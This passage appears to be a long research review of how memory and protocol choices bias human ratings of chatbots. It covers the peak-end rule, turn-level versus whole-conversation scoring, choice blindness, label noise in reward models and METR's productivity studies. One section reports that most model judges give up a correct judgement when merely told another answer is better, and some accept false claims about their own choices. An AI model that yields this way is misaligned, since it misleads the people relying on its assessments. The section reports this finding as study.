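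The two definitions also treat erratic models differently, and a larger number of conversations doesn't remove this effect. Suppose two models have the same average turn score, but one model's scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other's with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of six turns will typically be about 1.27 standard deviations above the average. If half of a rating depends on the best turn, the erratic model gains about 0.63 points and the steady one about 0.32, so the erratic model leads by about 0.3 points. If raters remember the worst turn instead, it trails by the same amount. (The calculation assumes normally distributed scores and ignores the limits of the scale.)

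Guo and colleagues tested several definitions of "peak". Combining the end of the day with its best episode explained 12.3% of the variation in life satisfaction, and combining it with the worst explained 12.5%. Both did better than defining the peak as the episode furthest from the day's average. We can learn little from this about which moment a chatbot's rater would remember, because the two results are so close and life satisfaction is so far removed from a rating of the day.

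Which moments decide the rating may also vary between conversations. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that a hopeful moment may have no effect on how people rate an episode that ends in disappointment. In that case, a clever fix in the third turn would not raise a model's rating if the user discovered in the sixth that it didn't work.

### What happens in searches and conversations

*Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) studied the setting most similar to a chat session with a language model. In this laboratory experiment, people carried out complex search tasks that took several queries, reading the results of one query before deciding what to ask next, much as a chatbot user does. Their satisfaction with the whole session was most closely related to the last query, which is a recency effect.

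But people stop searching when they have found what they need or when they give up, so the last query often decides whether the search succeeded. A person who rated the session only on its success would produce the same pattern without any bias. The results for individual queries don't settle the role of the peak either, because the average usefulness of the pages people opened and the usefulness of the best one were both good signs of satisfaction.

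*Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations* (Uno, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the peak-end rule on three-minute video calls between strangers who were looking for a partner for a later task. After each call, the speakers answered questions about how far their interests conflicted, who had more power and other aspects of how much they depended on each other. Nobody had rated the calls as they happened, so Uno used a small language model, Llama 2, to estimate what each speaker would have answered after every remark.

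The simple peak-end rule predicted answers less accurately than the mean of the estimated moments. Uno measured accuracy with R², which is 0 for a method that does as well as giving everyone the average answer and negative for one that does worse. On mutual dependence, the rule scored −0.50 and the mean scored −0.24. The rule also scored lower than the mean on the other four aspects, although on one of them the gap was small enough to be chance.

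Uno also tried a version that learned its own weights for the peak and the end, and it beat the mean on all five aspects. But it could also learn a constant, which allowed it to predict roughly the same answer for everyone regardless of the conversation, and it was no better than a method that always did this. Uno writes that the simple rule beat the mean too, but the thesis's results show the opposite.

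This is a weak test because the language model estimated the moments poorly. It often gave the same answer after every remark, which leaves no real peak to find. When Uno asked it to judge whole conversations, its answers were further from the participants' own than a simple average would have been. The participants were also judging their dependence on each other, not how good the conversation was.

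The thesis describes one study with a more relevant outcome, in which Kim, Levy and Liu predicted how satisfied people were after talking to a social chatbot. A neural network that processed the turns in order made the most accurate predictions. This suggests that the order of the turns matters, but it doesn't show that people gave extra weight to the best or worst moment or to the ending.

Other researchers have taken such effects for granted. Zhang and colleagues needed overall satisfaction scores for 112 of their programming conversations, but the users had not left any, so student annotators assigned them "by applying the recency effect from psychology". The annotators agreed in more than 70% of cases, but they were all working from the same assumption, so their agreement is not evidence that users feel this way.

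The assumption may also have affected the team's next conclusion, that language models tended to overestimate satisfaction compared with the students. Failures were most common near the end of the longer conversations, and conversations that had started badly rarely recovered. Extra weight on the ending would therefore tend to lower the human scores and make the models' scores look too high. The models may really have overestimated satisfaction, but we can't tell by how much from human scores built on an untested rule.

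Hong and colleagues use the peak-end rule to explain a similar gap. They asked language models to read comments from about 10,000 baseball fans and guess how each fan had rated the day out. When the guesses were far off, they were usually too low, because fans who complained about queues or parking still gave high ratings. The rule would explain this if an exciting game affected the ratings more than the queues did. But nobody recorded how the fans felt from moment to moment, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead give too much weight to negative words.

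None of these studies asked people to rate each turn of a chat with a language model, then the whole chat, and checked which turns the final rating followed. The case for applying the peak-end rule to chatbot ratings therefore rests on indirect evidence. The evidence that the ending matters is decent, since a randomised trial and the search study both support it, although the search result has another explanation. The evidence for the peak is thin, and nobody has established which moment would count as the peak.

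### When the ending deserves more weight

A rater can be right to give extra weight to the last turn, depending on what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose someone asks for help with a broken program, and the model fails four times before it produces a fix that works. The last reply matters far more than the others if the score is supposed to reflect whether the user ended up with a working program. Model B in the table might be the more useful of the two for this reason. But a rating based mostly on the last reply would be too high as a measure of the model's typical reply.

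Psychologists have had a similar argument about pain. In Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, three researchers who had disagreed about duration neglect set out what they did and did not accept. They agreed that ignoring duration is often proper. Someone who asks how painful a colonoscopy was usually wants to hear about the worst moment and doesn't expect to be told how long the procedure took.

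Ariely and Loewenstein disagreed with Kahneman about how many of the earlier findings came from participants misreading the question. They thought that participants asked about "total pain" may have reported typical pain instead, which would make duration neglect partly a misunderstanding. Kahneman replied that duration had also made no difference when people ranked films or chose between medical tests. Ariely and Loewenstein doubted that those studies tested the effect of duration fairly, partly because many of the patients had been sedated, which can disturb the sense of time.

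An instruction to rate a conversation's "overall quality" is at least as ambiguous as one to rate total pain. Two equally careful raters could read the same transcript, and one could score the outcome while the other scored the average reply. Scharbert and colleagues found that the wording changes how much the peak and end influence ratings, which suggests that such differences in interpretation matter in practice.

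Giving the ending extra weight is harder to justify when the last turn has no substance. Many conversations end with the user saying thanks and the model replying politely, which is hard to get wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the models failed on none of the 21 polite greetings but on 62% of the requests to fix bugs. A rater who gives the goodbye as much weight as the bug fix is rewarding the model for politeness. The thanks may still be evidence that the model helped, because users who didn't get an answer are less likely to say thank you.

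Duration neglect can be a problem even when a conversation ends with the solution. Suppose one model solves a problem on its second attempt, with turn scores of 2 and 5, and another on its sixth, with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5. If the peak is the best turn, the peak-end rule gives both conversations a 5, even though the second user saw five failed attempts. The mean scores, 3.5 and 2.5, at least rank the faster model higher. Ariely and colleagues agreed that people take duration into account when something draws their attention to it. Raters may therefore be more likely to notice the difference when they see the two conversations side by side than when they score them on separate days.

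There are also good reasons to give the worst moment extra weight. If model C's third reply recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, five good replies would not make up for it, and a safety benchmark should probably rank C last. The worst-turn version of the rule would rank C last, but it would also do so if C's mistake were a clumsy joke.

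## Should raters score each turn or the whole conversation?

If a benchmark maker worries that raters give too much weight to how a conversation ends, they could have raters score every turn and calculate the conversation's score from those ratings. This relies less on memory, but it can miss faults that only show across several replies. Turn ratings have separated good chatbots from bad ones better than a final score in some experiments and worse in others. Most of these experiments used chatbots older than ChatGPT, so their results may not hold for current models.

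*ToolTurns* (2026) tests models that use software tools during a dialogue. Its model judges score each dialogue as a whole on five aspects, including consistency and efficiency, and separately decide whether the model fully met each of the user's requests.

### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu et al., 2022) compared five ways of rating the same chatbots. In the first two, a crowdworker chatted with one bot for six turns, marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In the third, the worker chose between two bots' replies to each message, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation. In the fourth, workers read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. The fifth was the same, except that each bot had been talking to itself.

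Every comparison was between BlenderBot, a Facebook model with 2.7 billion parameters, and one of three other models: a version that could give shorter replies, a version with 90 million parameters, and a model of the same size as BlenderBot trained on Reddit posts but not on dialogue. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate when raters said which bot they would prefer to talk to.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
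|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between conversations with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Yes/no mark at each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score for the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best for every pair of models. Choosing at each turn worked best when one model had no dialogue training, because its replies often made little sense in context. Comparing whole conversations worked best when one model gave shorter replies, and a single final score worked slightly better than the other methods when one model was smaller.

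Most of the figures for the two per-turn methods are slightly inflated, because Smith and colleagues left out the opening turns and combined the rest by majority, which they had found generally gave BlenderBot bigger wins. If every choice from the second turn onwards counts equally, BlenderBot's win rate in turn-by-turn choices falls to 67% for the first pair and 82% for the third, but rises to 52% for the second. BlenderBot did poorly on the first turn against the smaller model, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

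These rates determine how many judgements a benchmark needs. By a standard calculation, raters must make about 25 choices between whole conversations for the first pair, 540 for the second and 47 for the third to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For choices at each turn, the numbers are about 65, 4,900 and 17, though the true numbers would be higher because several choices come from the same conversation. Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324 choices between conversations and 231 between replies for each pair and question, with about six hours of work for each method. Neither number was enough to reliably distinguish BlenderBot from its smaller version.

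A more sensitive method may not be more accurate. Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be better, so they counted a higher win rate as a success for the method. But they suggest that seeing two conversations side by side makes a difference in length obvious. If raters just like long replies, the method that best separates these two models may also be the most biased.

The last two rows are the fairest comparison of turn and conversation ratings, because the same people gave both ratings to the same conversations. The final score separated the models better for all three pairs and all three questions. However, it had five levels and the turn marks had only two, so part of its advantage may come from the finer scale.

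### Do later turns count for more?

Smith and colleagues based their expectations about final scores on the primacy effect, in which early information shapes the overall judgement most, and the recency effect, in which late information does. The recency effect tends to be stronger when people judge immediately, as the workers in this experiment did.

To test this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each final score from the marks for the six turns. Later turns generally had more weight, which they describe as a possible recency bias. This is more direct evidence about chatbot ratings than the earlier findings from search sessions, but the pattern has other explanations. A rater's mark for the sixth reply may already reflect an opinion of the whole conversation, and the bot can't contradict itself until it has made a claim. Marking every turn may also have changed the final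 scores. The regression tested the position of each turn, so it can't show whether the best or worst turn had extra weight.

Other studies differ on which turns matter most. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the preceding turns did. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that early turns counted for more. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) has a model learn how much weight to give each turn, rather than assuming either pattern.

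### Labelling faults instead of rating quality

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, introduced ABC-Eval, which replaces opinions about each reply with yes/no questions about what the chatbot did. For example, annotators say whether a reply contradicts something the bot said earlier, ignores the user or gets a fact wrong. The method began with 16 such questions, and a chatbot's score on each is the share of its replies for which the answer is yes.

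Annotators found it hard to watch for many faults at once. In the first pilot, they applied four to nine labels at a time, and agreement was 0.18 (Krippendorff's alpha). In the second, the team split the work into tasks of one to four labels, and agreement rose to 0.49. The second pilot also had more highly educated annotators, but agreement rose among those with graduate-level education too, from 0.39 to 0.50. The final version trains annotators on three practice conversations and excludes those who make too many mistakes.

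In the main study, 46 students held 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chatbots, and paid annotators evaluated the conversations in four ways. The annotators agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most ratings or choices. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports that agreement among these annotators on whole-conversation ratings ranged from 0.13 for grammar to 0.41 for informativeness, and was 0.29 for overall quality.

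The team also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each measure could separate at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot.

| Method | Pairs separated by an average measure | Pairs separated by overall quality | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels | 3.3 | not rated | 15.2 |
| Rating of each reply | 3.3 | 4 | 19.9 |
| Rating of the conversation | 2.3 | 1 | 2.8 |
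| Choice between two conversations | 0.8 | 1 | 4.4 |

(The 15.2 minutes are for the final, shorter set of labels.)

On average, behaviour labels were no more sensitive than ratings of each reply, so the gain over conversation ratings seems to come mostly from judging replies one at a time. But some labels were much more sensitive than the most similar rating. The self-contradiction label separated five pairs, while consistency ratings separated two, whether annotators rated replies or conversations.

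The comparison favours the slower methods because it gave each method the same number of conversations rather than the same amount of labour. Annotators could rate more than 170 whole conversations in the time it takes to label 32, if the benchmark had that many. The test for behaviour labels also compares proportions of replies. Replies from one conversation are not independent, so the test can make differences look more certain than they are. Finch and colleagues say that a single rating may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and they recommend adding behaviour labels to find specific weaknesses.

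### Taking part or reading afterwards

In Smith's experiment, people who chose between replies were taking part in the chat, while people who chose between conversations read transcripts of chats they had not been in. Some of the difference between the two methods could therefore come from participation rather than from when people gave their ratings.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, isolated the effect of taking part in a chat by having outside readers rate chats that the participants had already rated. The chats came from a collection of 1,920 short conversations in which people acted out happy or unhappy situations with four chatbots. For individual conversations, the readers' scores correlated with the participants' at only 0.32. The participants ranked the chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations, but the readers' rankings showed no significant difference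 between the two.

The readers also hardly agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.05 for politeness and 0.11 for the overall rating, which limits how well their ratings could correlate with anyone else's. If the 0.32 correlation comes from the average of three readers, that average would have a reliability of only about 0.27, and its correlation with even a perfect measure of the participants' experience could hardly exceed 0.52. The low correlation therefore reflects a lot of noise and is weak evidence that readers were judging something different from the participants.

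Noise matters less for ranking chatbots, because it averages out. The correlation between readers and participants rose to 0.97 for the chatbots' average scores. The two groups' rank orders matched less well, at 0.61, but the reported p-value implies that there were only eight averages to rank, presumably one for each chatbot in each kind of situation.

The follow-up study by Finch and colleagues suggests that taking part in the conversation makes less difference than this. Participants and paid outside annotators agreed at 0.23 on a conversation's overall quality, not much less than the 0.29 among the annotators. Participants and outsiders also saw similar gaps between chatbots, except when the outsiders were chatbot developers, who saw larger gaps. Choices between conversations varied more from group to group than ratings did. The two groups of non-expert outsiders gave the most similar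 results for consistency and informativeness, which Finch and colleagues attribute to these outsiders' emotional distance from the chat.

Readers of newer systems' conversations also disagree a lot. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time, for a kappa of 0.30. Guessing another person's feelings is also hard outside chatbot conversations. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), readers labeled the emotions in online posts, and their agreement with the writers' own labels was low, with kappas from 0 to 0.45.

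Participants' final scores are also an imperfect record of their experience. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people rated chatbots more generously than their interview answers suggested, and the two measures were only weakly correlated. However, a program scored the interview answers, so some of the mismatch may come from scoring errors.

### Replies that got worse over time

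Turn ratings can reveal a change in quality that a final score would hide. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, tested this with 38 people and a negotiation exercise. Each of the 23 turns had two possible replies, one by a human scriptwriter and one by the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Each person saw about half of the turns, chose the better reply at each one, and rated all of those replies after finishing.

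Ratings of the model's replies fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of the human-written replies rose. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the gap shifted in the human's favour by about 0.03 points per turn, or 0.6 over the whole exercise. But the choices people had made during the exercise showed no significant trend. Most people preferred the human reply at 20 of the 23 turns, and the model's share was 5% at turn 12 and 68% at turn 19. Only about 19 people chose at each turn, so noise could easily hide a modest trend.

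The script may also have put the model at a disadvantage, because the user's lines were written around the human replies. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate replies in three more scenarios, the human replies again improved relative to the model's, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067).

If the decline is real, the size of the model's deficit depends on the protocol. A rater who judged only by the last reply would put the model about 0.3 points further behind than one who averaged all 23 turns. Raters who overweight the ending but still consider the rest would fall in between.

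### How much of the conversation should a rater see?

Someone who rates a single reply needs some idea of what came before it. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations, and showed them none, some or all of the earlier messages. Raters were most generous when they saw no earlier messages. They couldn't tell, for example, that the user had already mentioned the recommended film, so they had fewer reasons to mark a reply down.

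Seeing more of the earlier conversation made raters agree more about whether a reply was relevant. Kappa rose from 0.53 with no earlier messages to 0.70 with all of them. Raters agreed most about usefulness when they saw some of the earlier messages (0.68) and least when they saw all of them (0.56). Raters judging usefulness also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with the earlier conversation. Only about 15% of usefulness labels were the same with no context as with full context. Random labels on a three-point scale would usually match more often than that, so the context must have shifted the labels in a particular direction.

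Siro and colleagues also gave raters less to read, showing them only the reply and the message in which the user first said what they wanted. Agreement was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the full conversation. Raters agreed less when they were given summaries written by GPT-4, at 0.60 and 0.63. But users in these conversations rarely changed their minds, so the first request may be a worse guide in other conversations. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they could not check whether the raters who agreed most were right.

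### Why the protocols can disagree without a peak-end bias

Suppose a model suggests restarting the router in its second, fourth and sixth replies. Raters who see each reply with only the message before it might give every reply a 4, while someone who reads the whole conversation might reasonably give the conversation a 3 because of the repetition. The peak-end rule would predict a 4, so it can't explain the lower score, which reflects a fault the turn raters couldn't see.

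Choosing between two replies at every turn can hide repetition even from a rater who sees everything. Only the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, so a model whose suggestion was rejected can make it again without repeating anything in the conversation. Each model can also build on the other's chosen replies. ABC-Eval avoids these problems by asking annotators to look for repetition and contradiction in finished conversations, but they then have to remember earlier messages or search for them.

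Rating each turn also interrupts the conversation. The workers in Smith's study had to write a reason for each choice before they could continue, which ordinary users don't do. Having outsiders rate the turns afterwards avoids the interruption but loses the participant's point of view.

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for rating each turn because a score for the whole conversation can dilute the few turns that determine a user's satisfaction. Averaging the turn ratings can have the same effect. Fourteen replies rated 4 and one rated 1 still average 3.8. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of replies predicted to leave the user dissatisfied.

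Their data, from 90 people who rated replies in their own conversations, also show how much a turn rating depends on the rater. A method that reused scores from a person's earlier conversations predicted that person's new ratings better (correlation 0.33) than any model judge that knew nothing about the person (at most 0.21). If different people rate the turns and the whole conversation, the two sets of scores may differ just because some people are stricter.

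In Smith's experiment, BlenderBot beat the model without dialogue training 93% of the time when raters chose between replies at each turn, but 70% of the time when they chose between whole conversations the models had held with people. Several differences between the two methods could have contributed to this gap. The raters who chose between replies took part in the chat, saw both models answer the same message, and judged immediately, while those who chose between conversations did none of these things. The 93% also came from a majority vote within each conversation. Raters of whole conversations may also have given extra weight to peaks or endings, but the gap is not evidence that they did.

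## How well do raters remember what they saw, chose and did?

Memory can distort ratings in other ways besides making people overweight the end of a conversation. People forget which answer they have just chosen, misremember how much of their work came from a model, and let earlier items affect their judgement of later ones. Experiments have found all of these errors, but there is less evidence that they change benchmark scores. A website that records a vote when the rater clicks doesn't depend on the rater remembering the vote. Memory matters more when people report things afterwards, such as their reasons for a choice or how much time a model saved them.

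### When the page shows the wrong choice

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with answers from language models. Fifty people each saw 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. The two answers appeared side by side, and people clicked on the better one. On half the trials, a new page then showed one answer alone and asked why they had chosen it. For each person, four of these trials showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

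People pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials (9%). Of the 50 people, 39 never pointed out a swap, so the other 11 must have pointed out 18 of their 44 (41%). Some raters apparently noticed much more than others, although Wu calls the effect uniform.

Wu also compared the written reasons with both answers.

| What the written reasons reflected | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rater said that the answer was not the one they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
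| The answer the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

These figures suggest people remembered more than the 91% implies. On more than a third of trials, they gave reasons that fitted their real choice, even though the answer they had chosen was no longer on the screen. They clearly adopted the swapped answer on only about a fifth. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

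Some people may also have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the rater explicitly said so, and complaints about the answer's quality did not count. Nine people who had pointed out no swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire, though some may have worked it out only then. Language models first sorted the reasons, and a second review moved 13 trials to a different category, so the shares in the table are approximate.

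Participants may also have had only weak preferences to remember. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close. Someone who barely prefers one answer could easily forget which one they chose.

The swap was also artificial, since participants' clicks showed their real choices and only the page that followed was false. The experiment therefore shows that people remember their choices poorly, but it doesn't show that ordinary recorded votes are wrong. Wu argues that a rater who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same corrupted label as one who never notices, which is true only if something else has already corrupted the label.

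A software bug could attach raters' votes to the wrong answers. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months. If a similar bug switched raters' votes, asking them to confirm their choices would probably catch few of the errors, and it might even do harm. In other choice blindness experiments, people who accepted a swapped choice between two faces later tended to prefer the face they had first rejected, and people shown false records of their political views shifted their voting intentions.

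Raters' written reasons are more vulnerable to memory errors than their votes are. A benchmark maker might ask raters to explain their choices to learn what makes one model better. If raters write these explanations from memory on a later page, some explanations will be about whatever is on the screen at the time.

### Model judges told that they chose the other answer

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen model judges. Each judge chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked for more detail. Unlike the human raters, the judges still had both answers and their own explanation in the conversation, so they needed to check the text rather than remember it.

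Nine of the fifteen accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. The judges gave way much more often when Wu described their choice correctly but told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% for the thirteen models with usable data. (A coding error spoiled this condition for the other two.)

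In another version, the judges gave only a letter at first, with no explanation. Removing the reasoning made only four of the fifteen models significantly more likely to accept the false claim. Six still detected it almost every time, apparently by rereading the answers, and one became less likely to accept it. Wu's summary, that acceptance rose from near zero to over 50%, describes the most extreme case, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's conclusion that detection relies on shallow text matching therefore fits only some of the models. The fifteen are also older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so current judges may behave differently.

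### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiment used no raters. It tested how reversing some of the preferences in the training data, whatever the cause, affects a reward model. Wu swapped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

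Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in unaltered test pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score, hardly changed at first. For the smaller model, it started at about 67% and fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

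The reward-model formula explains how the gap can shrink so much while accuracy holds up. If raters prefer an answer with probability p, and a share s of labels is swapped at random, the proportion of labels that favour that answer becomes

p′ = p(1 − 2s) + s.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer an answer and a quarter of the labels are swapped. Then p′, the share of labels favoring that answer, is 62.5%, and the score gap that fits the data falls from 1.10 to 0.51, though the same answer still scores higher. A reward model trained on noisier labels should be less confident, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show damage.

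Wu found better evidence of damage in a test where the reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had swapped, the worse the chosen answers were, as scored by the reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, choosing this way was no better than picking at random, because those labels contain no information. But the reward model trained on them still gave its chosen answers higher scores as it had more to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

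Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage than swapping the 30% with the largest, which is a reason to worry about raters who are inconsistent on close comparisons. But the 91% from the human experiment can't be used as a swap rate here, because the raters did not cause those swaps.

### Whose idea was it?

When people are asked how much a chatbot helped them, their answer depends on remembering what it contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this memory with 184 people. Each person produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so some of the chatbot's ideas had a sentence by the person, and some of the person's ideas had a sentence by the chatbot.

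About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether the idea had been their own and whether they had written the sentence themselves. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
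| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people wrote their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, they usually said the idea was theirs too. They identified its source correctly only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They seemed hardly aware of this, since their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for these ideas, compared with 85 when both the idea and the sentence were their own. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, people were no more confident in their correct answers about the idea than in their wrong ones.

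Forgetting explains only part of this. The test showed the sentences but not the original ideas, and 58% of participants said that writing style could help them decide. A person who recognised their own style in a sentence could reasonably guess that the idea was theirs too. That guess is right only when the idea and the sentence came from the same source, which matches the pattern in the table. According to a statistical model of the answers, participants remembered, rather than guessed, the source of an estimated 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences.

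These errors could affect how much credit a model gets in surveys that ask who contributed what. The chatbot supplied half of the ideas, but averaging the rates in the table suggests that people would attribute only about 40% of ideas to it. For the sentences, the errors in the two directions almost cancel, so people would credit it with very nearly the half it helped to write.

The experiment did not ask anyone to rate the chatbot, so this is only a guess about ratings. It also made people paste their chatbot-assisted ideas directly from the chat instead of typing their own. People who edit and argue with a model's suggestions may remember them better, or find it even harder to say whose they are.

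### Time saved, as estimated and as logged

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) checked developers' estimates of how much AI had helped them against the time they had logged. The team works at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

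Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%, but their logged times were 19% longer with AI. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% increase contradicts their estimate.

The developers reported their own times after each task rather than being timed with a stopwatch, but each report only required them to remember one recent task. For the final estimate, they had to sum up the whole study and also imagine how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI, which they had never seen. The error is therefore partly a wrong guess about how long those tasks would have taken, and not just a memory error.

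The developers' expectations probably influenced their final estimate, which was only four percentage points from their forecast. Some also found work with AI less effortful, which may have made it feel quicker. Still, their forecasts correlated with the logged times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. They misjudged the effect of AI, and in the additive model this error would act like a bias towards one system.

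The slowdown in the original trial is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from that trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown, but both probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they might have had to do them without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

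It is harder to say whether people still overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time. This speedup is far larger than the follow-up trial measured, but the two studies had different participants and tasks, and the trial missed work where AI helps most. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

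The survey contains some signs of exaggeration. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR found public results of the work for two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about its 2025 trial. That trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both estimates and field measurements from the same people on the same measure. The direct evidence for a gap between the two therefore still comes from 16 developers who used early-2025 tools.

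Asking users how much time a model saved would have the same weakness. If two models are equally fast but one makes the work feel easier, users may wrongly report that it saved more time.

### How earlier items affect later ones

Raters usually judge many items in a row, and their memory of one can affect their judgement of the next. A poor translation can make the next one seem better by comparison, or it can act as an anchor and pull the next score down. A rater who has just answered "true" several times may feel that a "false" is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

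Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in existing data. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × correct score + noise.

If raters judged every item on its own merits, β₁ would be zero. A positive β₁ means that each score moves towards the previous one, and a negative β₁ means that it moves away.

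When reliable workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, raising the previous score by one standard deviation raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. The effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers were still getting used to the scale at first. Among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, the effect was 0.19.

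In a more direct comparison, translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The regression implies a difference of only about 0.07. The regression probably underestimates the effect, because its "correct" score was the average from workers who had all seen the translations in the same order, so that average contained some of the same bias. The direct comparison may overestimate the effect, because some good translations will have followed other good ones by chance.

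Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the difference from 0.18 to 0.12, because they had all seen the same order. Mathur and colleagues don't expect the bias to affect the ranking of translation systems much. The systems' outputs appeared in random order, so over many sentences each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to test an automatic scoring tool. If every worker gets a different random order, the bias becomes noise that averages out.

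Workers on two yes-or-no tasks showed the opposite effect, switching answers too often. The effect was stronger when they had to say which of two events in a text came first. If a pair was so unclear that a reliable worker would otherwise have been equally likely to give either answer, the regression implies that the worker would repeat their previous answer only about 43% of the time. On the other task, judging whether one sentence followed from another, the figure was about 48%. When people rated news headlines for emotions, there was no reliable effect among the better workers.

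Judgements can also drift over a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each received 50 tweets in random order. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. Beck and colleagues think tiredness or boredom may be the cause, so this drift may have little to do with memory.

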